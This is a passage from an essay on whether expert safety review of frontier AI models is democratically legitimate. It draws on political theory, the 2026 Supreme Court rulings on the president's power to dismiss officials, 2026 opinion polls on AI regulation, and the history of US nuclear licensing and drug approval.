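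A defender of guardianship can reply that even if nobody is morally superior, people with more technical knowledge are still better qualified to rule. Dahl answered that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests, and that rulers who aren't accountable to them will drift towards serving themselves. This generalization has exceptions. It is convincing for decisions that last decades, which give rulers time to drift, but less so for a single technical finding.

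Dahl thought people could delegate a task to specialists and keep control, as long as they could take it back. He thought Americans had lost control over nuclear weapons without ever deciding to give it up. The same test is useful for AI. Congress could abolish an agency that reviews models, but the public couldn't take back a model's weights once they were published.

### Citizens' ends and experts' means

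In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that citizens should choose society's aims, while legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens can't all master epidemiology or machine learning, and a society that expected them to would have little time for anything else. Citizens remain in charge as long as the legislators, officials and experts actually pursue the aims they chose.

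Citizens who lack the knowledge to check an expert's reasoning may also be unable to tell whether the expert is pursuing their aims. Christiano's answer, in his 2012 essay *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, depends on people whose knowledge overlaps. A voter can't follow a paper on AI deception, but a legislator's scientific adviser can follow most of it, and a journalist can follow the adviser. Rival parties also have reason to expose experts who say what the other party wants. This works tolerably well for economics, which has thousands of practitioners with different politics. AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other, so these checks are weaker.

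The harder objection is that aims and means don't separate cleanly, because an evaluator who decides how much evidence is enough is making a value judgment. Christiano's scheme can partly answer this if legislators make the aim more precise, for instance by setting the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe of a given size, but American lawmakers haven't done so.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they obey as ones they could endorse on reflection. When they have no control over the people who decide, they have no good reason to expect that they could endorse the laws, and obeying becomes "blind deference". She objects on these grounds to rule by experts, and also to citizens' assemblies with the power to decide, because everyone outside the assembly would have to defer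 blindly to its members.

Lafont argues that deference isn't blind while people keep some control, including the ability to contest a decision and get an answer. This is her reply to the objection that modern life consists largely of deference, as when passengers fly without checking the aircraft's wiring. She defends constitutional courts for the same reason, since one citizen can sue and force the majority to give its reasons. By that standard METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic did badly, but nobody has to obey METR. Blind deference would become a serious charge if a government let an evaluator's secret findings block a model, and the company and its customers could not see why.

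The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk partly blames the way scientists give advice. She argues in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) that scientific findings are uncertain and incomplete, and that they depend on what scientists choose to study. A committee that settles its disagreements and reports a consensus hides these limits from the citizens and politicians who have to judge its advice. Pamuk wants advisers to make their disagreements public. She would revive the "science court", which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s, but have ordinary citizens give the verdict after hearing opposing experts question each other.

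Companies could exploit a format that always presents two sides, because it can make a fringe view look respectable. Tobacco firms spent decades paying people to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Cross-examination offers some protection, since a hired sceptic has to defend his evidence in front of people who know the subject, but much would depend on who picked the experts. In AI, the disagreement is real. When evaluators' estimates of a danger differ a hundredfold, a single agreed sentence in a report would hide the size of that disagreement, which is the most useful thing they know.

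Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) objects to the whole enthusiasm for participation. He opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, and gives five reasons:

- Much of what companies do with AI isn't the kind of power that requires public authorisation in the first place.
- Participation duplicates institutions that already exist, such as legislatures and regulators.
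- It takes time and money, which some people can spare far more easily than others.
- The people who take part can overlook those who don't, and create new moral problems.
- It is a poor remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand, such as discriminatory software.

The point about time and money is a good one. The point about authorisation is persuasive for an app that recommends films, but much less so for a model whose agents can break into a stranger's computers. The claim of duplication assumes that some existing body can act, but in the United States no public body can stop a release. Himmelreich concludes that AI needs better and more democratic public administration, not mass participation. Applied to frontier models, that is a case for putting safety review into law.

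### The president's power to dismiss

American courts and presidents have been arguing over a legal version of steps 4 and 5. On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, based on the premise that officials with executive power must answer to the elected president, and through him to the people. The order required independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review, and made the president's and attorney general's readings of the law binding on agency staff. It exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks.

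A month later Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them didn't fit his priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that law in 1935. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three for the president and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that voters can control officials only through a president who can dismiss them, and that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that insulating officials from the president doesn't lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because they often end up doing what Congress wants instead.

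Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed, criticised the idea of expert rule itself. He traced independent agencies to scholars such as Woodrow Wilson, who in 1887 compared public meddling in administration to a rustic handling delicate machinery. Gorsuch thought the experts had never been very neutral. William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case, was a former congressman with ties to the timber business. Gorsuch also suggested that making policy "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values", even when technical experts do it, which is step 3 of the anti-elitist argument. He drew the uncomfortable conclusion that the president would now control all the powers Congress had given the agencies, including writing rules and settling disputes as well as enforcing laws.

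Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent accepted that accountability matters but argued that stability and impartiality are constitutional values too. She quoted the nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story's fear that officials would become "mere tools and creatures of the president". She also pointed out that presidents already influenced the commission by naming its chair and shaping its budget. Her reasoning also applies to juries, which, like regulators, do some of their work better when nobody can punish them for an unwelcome answer.

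Roberts's chain of control is also weak at the top, because a second-term president can't run again. Voters who dislike how his officials handle AI can punish only his party.

The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to keep her in post for the time being, because the president hadn't given her notice of the charges and a chance to respond. Roberts relied heavily on the fact that Congress had kept the first national banks out of the president's control from 1791. Brookings noted that his reasoning for the exception was not very extensive. The exception is also fragile, as Trump promised to try again to remove Cook, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*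 (2026).

DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents may now dismiss at will the heads of agencies that make rules, enforce them or judge cases. The dissent lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Karen Kornbluh holds up as a model for AI, among the agencies this could affect. A federal body with the power to block AI models would almost certainly fall under the same rule, since it would have no eighteenth-century predecessor to point to.

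Roberts left open how far the ruling reached beyond agencies like the trade commission, so purely investigative bodies might have been treated differently. In May 2025 the White House had dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the air-accident board, in a short email that gave no reason. Fortune (2026) reported the dismissal of a second member, Todd Inman, who called it a "political hit job". Brown sued, but on 31 October 2026 a federal judge dismissed his case, holding that board members wield executive power and that the president can therefore remove them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Higher courts could still disagree, but for now even an official who mainly investigates and recommends has no legal protection against being removed by the president.

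The ruling largely answers Jeremy Howard's worry that AI licensing would give an undemocratic board the final say, because in the United States the president could now dismiss the board's members at will. But it also increases the danger that a president will dismiss members for blocking a friend's model. The ruling does not affect private power, since METR, the planned Standards Authority and the companies' executives are all outside the chain that Roberts described.

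### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Opinion polls bear on only one of the five complaints, that the decision goes against what most people want, and on that one they are fairly clear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 86% favoured requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45% said not at all and 29% said not so much. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

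AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports interviews with 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those interviewed, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

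The question closest to the anti-elitist argument is in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October by a progressive polling project. It asked people to pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
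| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of the bodies listed | 17% |

Two-thirds of the same respondents wanted more regulation of AI, including 61% of Republicans, and 12% wanted less.

These answers are a problem for critics who speak for the people against the experts. The most popular choice was a group of unelected specialists, which beat the companies by more than two to one. It also beat a federal agency, which would have a far better democratic mandate. Some people evidently care more about independence than about elections, perhaps because they distrust politicians. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% said they could trust neither party on AI.

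The polls are weaker evidence of support for any actual reviewer. Even with three picks each, 52% of Navigator's respondents left out independent experts. The phrase "independent experts" is flattering and vague, so respondents could have been thinking of METR or of their own doctor. Navigator also asked whom people trust to regulate, not whether they want experts to have a veto. Quinnipiac's question about standards is better than most because it mentions a downside, but people might answer differently if the downside were a delayed medicine or a lead for China. "Independent safety standards" could also mean either a law or the private rulebook that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

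Question wording can change poll results a lot. In AP-NORC's poll the parties were about level on AI, with 23% trusting the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. That week the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave the Democrats a lead of 42% to 29%. Quinnipiac interviewed registered voters, not all adults, and it counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which 13% did. Some people who distrust both parties probably named one because they weren't offered that option.

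Polls also can't authorise anybody. Respondents face no consequences for their answers, hear no opposing case and need not agree on a text, whereas legislators have to choose a text and defend it. Politicians can ignore a view that 86% of people hold if very few of them will base their vote on it. In Navigator's survey, 21% put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to deal with, three times the share in December 2025 but far below the 61% who named the cost of living.

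### Who decides if the review goes

Even if a review is illegitimate, the case for abolishing it depends on who would decide instead, which varies by review.

If the voluntary evaluators disappeared, the same executives would make the decisions and the public would know less about them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts. Outsiders can observe what somebody did, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices "strong" on this measure, because reviewers see the evidence, advisory committees question it, and the regulator can order a recall. Rost rates software that predicts reoffending for judges only "strained", partly because its makers kept the method secret. Rost acknowledges that the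 ratings are one person's, but the three parts are still a useful checklist. Evaluators like METR supply some of the information about AI companies. They can't compel a justification or punish anybody, but nobody else could do so properly without that information.

A critic who cares about democratic mandates would have less reason to support closing the US government's testing centre. Its staff work for the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, so it already meets Roberts's standard. Without it, the president would have to rely on the companies' own claims about what their models can do.

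Elected bodies in Europe could democratically repeal the European Commission's power to recall an AI model, but the decisions that followed would be less democratic, because executives in California would choose which risks Europeans run. Europeans elect neither those executives nor the American officials who might restrain them.

The comparison sometimes favours the critic. If the planned Standards Authority gained the power to shut rivals out, three companies would be deciding for the whole industry. Scrapping that power would return the decisions to many competing firms. Giving it to an agency under an Act of Congress would be better still, because the agency would be better authorised to decide.

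Defenders of the market argue that companies have a kind of mandate, because an elected Congress has left release decisions to them, and that customers, competitors and courts restrain them. Congress is entitled to make that choice, but it is less clear that it has, because it may have failed to act only because it was deadlocked. Courts do restrain companies, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and can't recover more than the company has. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of being sued is weakest against the disasters that reviewers worry about most. Customers have no reason to punish a company for risks that fall on strangers.

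An anti-elitist objection won completely against the Second Bank of the United States, a mostly private central bank where the president appointed only five of the 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful", and easily won re-election. He could hardly have done better on the tests of mandate and public wishes, and his complaint about unaccountable directors was sound. But nobody took over the bank's work, and almost 80 years passed before Congress tried again, after financial panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. In the Cook case, Roberts blamed those crises in no small part on Jackson's crusade. Economic historians dispute how much of the 1837 panic was Jackson's doing, and the later ones had plenty of other causes, but without a central bank the country had no lender of last resort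 when its banks failed. Jackson could have asked Congress for a bank with more public directors instead.

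## Nuclear licensing and the right to be heard

In 1956, critics of American nuclear power complained that a few appointed officials were deciding in private which dangers other people would live with. Jackson had made a similar complaint about the bank's directors and shut the bank down, but the nuclear critics wanted a stricter review that the public could watch. For the next two decades, most people who made the anti-elitist argument about reactors thought the officials were too lax.

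### How an American reactor got its licence

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the president appointed, had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. A company needed the AEC's permission first to build a reactor and later to run it. The AEC's staff studied the company's application, which described the design and the site, and often met the company's engineers to work through problems. A panel of outside specialists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gave its opinion, and the commissioners decided. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone whose interests a licence might affect could ask for a hearing.

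These hearings came to look like trials. Objectors, called intervenors, put forward specific claims ("contentions") about what was wrong with the application. A licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical specialists, decided which contentions were worth arguing. On those, the two sides exchanged documents and questioned each other's witnesses. The board could refuse the licence or attach conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, kept most of this system.

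### The committee's letter about Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor, later named Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. A much smaller experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test two months earlier.

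*Controlling the Atom*, a history Mazuzan (1997) wrote with J. Samuel Walker for the regulator, describes the advisory committee's views. The committee wrote to the AEC on 6 June 1956 that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the committee's work on breeders, told officials that the members were less united than the letter suggested. He was about 95% confident that more experiments would settle the doubts, while some colleagues were closer to 50%. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view and let the commissioners decide "what probability of an accident they are willing to accept".

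Brooks's division of labour sensibly leaves the value judgment to officials with a public mandate, but the public didn't know that the officials were making one. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee on 28 June that he would attend the groundbreaking in August, although his agency hadn't yet approved the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read out the committee's conclusions, mainly to show that the AEC needed more money for research. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing the AEC, then asked for the letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and Anderson's staff sent it back. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

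On 1 August the commissioners approved a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Anderson accused them of "star chamber" proceedings, after the English court known for secret justice. The AEC argued that releasing one letter from a long exchange would mislead outsiders, and that advisers would be less frank if they expected publication. This defence had some merit. A week later the committee's chairman told his colleagues that he didn't think the AEC had gone against their advice, since it clearly intended to tie its own breeder research to the project. Still, an elected governor could not read the government advisers' views on a reactor in his state.

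Anderson got the law changed the following year. The nuclear industry badly wanted the Price-Anderson Act, which promised government money for accident victims beyond what private insurers would cover, and General Electric had warned that without it work on a plant near Chicago would stop. Anderson added provisions to the bill that made the advisory committee a permanent body, required it to report publicly on every reactor application, and required the AEC to hold a hearing on each one. The AEC's general manager disliked all three requirements but advised accepting them to get the rest of the bill. Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and forbid a licence whenever the committee objected, but the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment, so the committee's advice was public but not binding.

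Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo had meanwhile demanded a hearing on Fermi 1. Their motives were mixed, as it was an election year and the union movement wanted the government, not private companies, to build reactors. They lost at the hearing but won in a federal appeals court. In June 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the AEC could postpone its final safety decision until the reactor was ready to run. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, pointed out that by then the company would have spent millions and the momentum would be on its side.

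On 5 October 1966, a metal plate came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the containment kept the danger inside the plant. Engineers had added the plate late in the design as an extra safety measure. Brooks had written in 1956 that new reactors always produce surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail", which was why he wanted a prototype first. The AEC had not released this sort of advice.

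### The cooling hearings

If the main pipe of a water-cooled reactor breaks, the water boils away within seconds. The nuclear reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and emergency pumps have to flood the core before it melts. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim rules for the emergency systems in June 1971, and intervenors attacked them at one local hearing after another. The AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972 to settle the matter.

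According to Ford and Kendall (1974), who led the opposition, the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and a consortium of eighteen utilities faced sixty citizens' groups, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as the groups' technical arm. AEC employees sat on the board, so the agency was judging its own rules. Henry Kendall was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Daniel Ford, who questioned reactor engineers for days, had studied economics.

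The outsiders' best evidence came from the government's own experts. Documents and cross-examination showed that Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two members of the AEC's safety staff, had advised in 1971 that calculations of how the systems would perform were too uncertain to be a basis for licensing reactors. Philip Rittenhouse, of the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, named more than two dozen specialists who shared his doubts. The public would probably not have learned of this from the advisory committee. Its chairman had told the AEC that no member should take part in person, because the committee gave advice only in written reports "which represent a consensus" (ACRS, 1972). Publication had let people see the committee's conclusions, but they needed a hearing with cross-examination to learn how much the experts disagreed.

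In December 1973 the AEC tightened the rules, lowering the highest temperature that the fuel's metal casing could reach in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and limiting how much of the casing could corrode. The change was modest after a hearing that produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript, and the Union of Concerned Scientists thought it far too small. The institutional changes were larger. In 1973 the AEC took safety research away from the division developing reactors, and the next year Congress separated regulation from promotion altogether, as Anderson and Holifield had proposed in 1956.

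In tests on a larger reactor in Idaho from 1978, emergency cooling worked considerably better than in the official calculations, and in 1988 the NRC relaxed the rules on how companies had to calculate cooling performance. The critics were right that the AEC lacked the evidence to justify its confidence, but, judging by those tests, they were wrong about how badly the systems would perform.

### The Rasmussen study and its critics

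In a 1957 AEC study, experts put the yearly chance of a major release of radioactivity at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. By the study's own account, these numbers had no demonstrable basis in fact. In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better estimate. His team broke possible accidents down into chains of failures, estimated how likely each failure was, and combined the estimates.

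The final report came out in October 1975 and estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to its executive summary, accidents at 100 reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a falling meteorite was. Few people read the rest, which ran to thousands of pages.

Critics had begun objecting to the draft a year earlier. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) reported that the Union and the Sierra Club thought it seriously underestimated the hazards. In the same month the AEC's own regulatory staff sent Rasmussen lengthy comments on his calculations and asked him to explain and justify his results better (AEC, *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, 1974). Outsiders could not force the agency to reconsider the published report. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis in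 July 1977, after Representative Morris Udall wrote to it about his misgivings (NRC, 1979). The members included Frank von Hippel, a critic of the study, and Herbert Kouts, who had run the government's reactor safety research.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised Rasmussen's method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1978) and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they could not tell whether his probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought he had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also found that the summary of Rasmussen's report described it poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, broadcast a few days later, noted that this came as the Carter administration was trying to speed up the approval of new plants.

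The critics therefore won the argument about the summary, which was what most of the public had seen. They did not establish that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen had estimated, and experience hasn't settled that question either. Water-cooled reactors in the United States have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and one core has melted, at Three Mile Island in March 1979. If Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of at least one such accident in that time was about 22%. If the true risk was four times higher, it was about 63%. One accident is consistent with either figure, and Weinberg had this difficulty in mind when he called such questions trans-scientific.

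Three Mile Island also vindicated part of the study. Rasmussen had found that small leaks and human error accounted for much of the risk, while regulators and many of their critics had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

### Paying for objectors

Intervening was expensive. The sixty groups at the cooling hearings relied on donations and volunteers, while the utilities could usually recover their legal costs from electricity customers, including the objectors. Intervenors asked the NRC to help pay for lawyers and expert witnesses, but it declined in 1976, and since the early 1980s Congress has forbidden it to use its budget for this. Opponents of funding argue that taxpayers shouldn't subsidise one side of a dispute, especially a side that can gain from delay. Since 2011, Canada's nuclear regulator has paid some participants' costs, with a separate committee recommending who gets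 the money. That seems better than limiting the right to be heard to people who can afford to hire an engineer.

### Judges and voters

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court limited the right to be heard. An appeals court had overturned an Atomic Energy Commission rule about nuclear waste because the agency hadn't given objectors enough chance to test the evidence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that judges may not add procedures that Congress and the agency have not chosen, and that Congress had "made a choice to at least try nuclear energy". The Court also found that the law did not require the advisory committee to explain one of its reports in terms a layperson could follow, as the appeals court had wanted.

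The ruling was sound in democratic theory, since elected legislators can require more hearings if they want them. It was less helpful to people living near a reactor, who had a right to read the committee's report but not to have anyone explain it.

Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was complete when the government put it to a referendum on 5 November 1978. Voters rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and it has never run. In December parliament banned nuclear power stations. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some opposition voters probably cared more about removing him than about reactors. He stayed in office and won a bigger majority the next year.

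No other decision in this history had a clearer public mandate than the Zwentendorf vote. It didn't settle whether the plant was safe, and experts continued to disagree in public. Voters also still faced risk from power generation, because utilities built a coal-fired power station a few kilometres away, using the grid connection intended for the reactor, and coal smoke kills people too. Voters were entitled to prefer one risk to the other, but they were asked only about the nuclear one.

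### What hearings cost

The strongest case against hearings comes from a few American plants. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its reactor at Shoreham, New York, in the 1980s, but the county government refused to help plan an evacuation. The company gave up the plant in 1989, after spending more than $5 billion and without ever selling its power commercially. Objectors at Seabrook, New Hampshire, also delayed a finished reactor for years over evacuation plans, and its main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Delay was ruinous because the companies had borrowed so much. At 10% interest, a company with $3 billion tied up in an idle reactor loses $300 million a year.

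Hearings explain much less of the general rise in cost. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues broke down five decades of American nuclear construction costs. Supervision, engineering and other costs outside the standard reactor hardware made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Safety rules accounted for part of the rise, but the study did not measure the effect of hearings separately, and hearings are a small part of regulation.

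The NRC licensed the country's two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, in under four years. Construction then ran about seven years late, and the cost rose from around $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) estimates that faster hearings would save industry, government and the public a total of $51.7 million over five years, less than 0.2% of the cost of Vogtle. A company could gain far more from starting up a year earlier than from lower legal bills, but only if the hearing was causing the delay.

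### The complaint changes sides

By 2025 the complaint about unaccountable officials was coming from people who wanted more reactors. Three months after his order on the accountability of agencies, President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It criticised the NRC for trying "to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" whatever the cost, and said that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its rules and at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and told it to "streamline the public hearings process". The advisory committee still exists because of Anderson's amendment, but the order reduced it to the minimum that the law allows.

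Part of the order's reasoning is sound. How much caution to require is a value question, and a president has a better claim to answer it than an engineer. Excessive fear of nuclear power can also cause deaths. One study estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from burning more coal. But the order attributes a shortage of reactors to the NRC when the main cause was the market, as utilities stopped ordering reactors for almost thirty years after 1978. It also declares that the regulator's assumption that even tiny radiation doses do some harm has no sound scientific basis. A president can't settle that scientific question by order, though he may decide how much radiation the public should accept.

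The NRC had changed much of the process by the end of 2026:

| | Before the 2025 orders | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners' votes on draft rules | Public, with reasons | Closed until the rule is final |
| Contested hearings | Usually began after the staff's review and often took years | Begin once a board accepts a contention and should end in about a year, or six months for the simplest cases |
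| Hearings that the law requires even without objectors | Held at the end of the review | Informal meetings early in the review |
| Advisory committee | Broad review of reactor applications | Focus on novel and safety-significant issues, under a rule due to take effect in early 2027 |

The first change is hard to defend as accountability. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the White House can take up to 90 days to review and alter a draft rule, and that it was unclear how the public would know if the White House had changed a safety requirement. The president gained more control over the NRC, while voters lost much of their ability to judge how he used it. In July, Axios (2025) quoted a source who said nuclear companies feared the disorder would delay them and damage confidence in their designs.

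The president also gained control over the commissioners. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, a year before *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened his legal position. Gardner reported for Reuters that nearly 30 former officials and employees condemned the move. Both remaining Democrats later told senators that they could be fired too. One of them, Matthew Marzano, said this could happen if he refused on safety grounds to approve a design the administration favoured (E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*). According to E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear*, a member of the White House's cost-cutting team told the agency's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had tested. The rule that the NRC issued in October 2026 is milder, and lets applicants use those departments' approvals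 as evidence that a design works safely.

Ho Nieh, who became chairman in 2026, denies that the agency is under attack. He said the new hearing rule "preserves public participation" (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The standards for a licence have not changed, and early hearings have the advantage of letting objectors speak before the staff decide.

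The details of the NRC's proposal are less favourable to objectors. The agency wanted them to supply more of their evidence in their first filing, often before the staff had written a safety evaluation they could criticise. It also proposed stricter tests for late objections. It wanted less exchange of documents between the parties, arguing that much more information is now online. Rosen and Colmar's doubts came to light in 1972 because outsiders had months to ask for documents and question officials. Intervenors on a six-month timetable without public funding would find it much harder to uncover similar doubts.

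Objections can still have an effect. The NRC had planned to let a batch of older requirements expire in January 2026, using a fast procedure that any significant adverse comment could halt. It received eleven comments, some of which challenged its plans for the rule on how a reactor would withstand an aircraft crash, so the NRC (2026) removed that provision from the batch. It handled the provision separately and issued a final rule in April, according to a list kept by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The comments led to a three-month delay and a more careful procedure.

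The advisory committee has kept some independence. In ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), its members supported the rewrite but warned that changing so many rules so quickly could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety weaknesses. They also found the guidance unclear about a dangerous kind of power surge that could matter in some very small reactors. Their letter makes the AEC's fear in 1957 that publicity would silence its advisers look exaggerated, though the committee prepared the letter in closed meetings with the staff. The committee's chairman has welcomed the plan to concentrate on new designs (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). That plan is reasonable for routine applications, provided the people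 who decide what counts as novel are not the ones trying to speed up licensing.

Nobody can yet say whether these changes have made reactors less safe, because no plant licensed under them is running. It is also unclear whether companies needed the changes. Opening remarks at a May hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) cited TerraPower, a reactor developer, as evidence that a capable applicant could get through the existing process smoothly.

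### What objectors caught and what they missed

The objectors did most for safety when they forced the disclosure of what specialists already knew, such as the doubts about emergency cooling. They needed powerful allies to do this. Murray was a commissioner, Anderson and Udall sat in Congress, and the most important witnesses in 1972 worked for the government. Objectors did less good when they tried to stop a plant by any available means. The disputes over evacuation at Shoreham and Seabrook cost billions of dollars, and it is hard to identify a reactor design that improved because of them.

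Hearings also failed to bring out the cause of the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. Objectors to the Three Mile Island reactor that melted argued at length about whether an airliner from the nearby airport might hit it. The accident happened because a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning had not gone out when Three Mile Island failed eighteen months later, and the objectors did not know about the problem.

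A public hearing on a frontier model would have the same weakness if outsiders had to guess at the dangers. For example, a citizen who wanted to challenge one of Anthropic's releases would have to start without the evidence that the company redacted from METR's assessment. Publishing near misses and staff disagreements would help that citizen more than taking part in the hearing would, without delaying any product.

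## Drug approval and the right to take a risk

Most people who have called the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) elitist wanted it to stop interfering, whereas objectors to nuclear plants wanted the government to be more careful. The FDA's critics usually spoke for dying patients, who have a better claim than any company to decide which risks to take.

### What a company has to prove

According to an FDA court brief (2007), federal law forbids a company to sell a new drug until the agency approves its application. The drug must first go through three phases of trials in people. In phase I, researchers give it to a few dozen people to find out whether it is safe enough for wider testing. In phase II, they look for signs that it works and for short-term side effects in a larger group. In phase III, they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands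 of patients. FDA specialists then judge whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. By industry figures for 2006 to 2015, about one in ten drugs that entered phase I reached the market, and about one in twenty cancer drugs did.

Congress wrote the main rules after two disasters. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the mixture, and FDA inspectors could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

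In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, worried about reports of nerve damage and repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. A 1962 law ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not object in time, and required companies to prove that a drug works through "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

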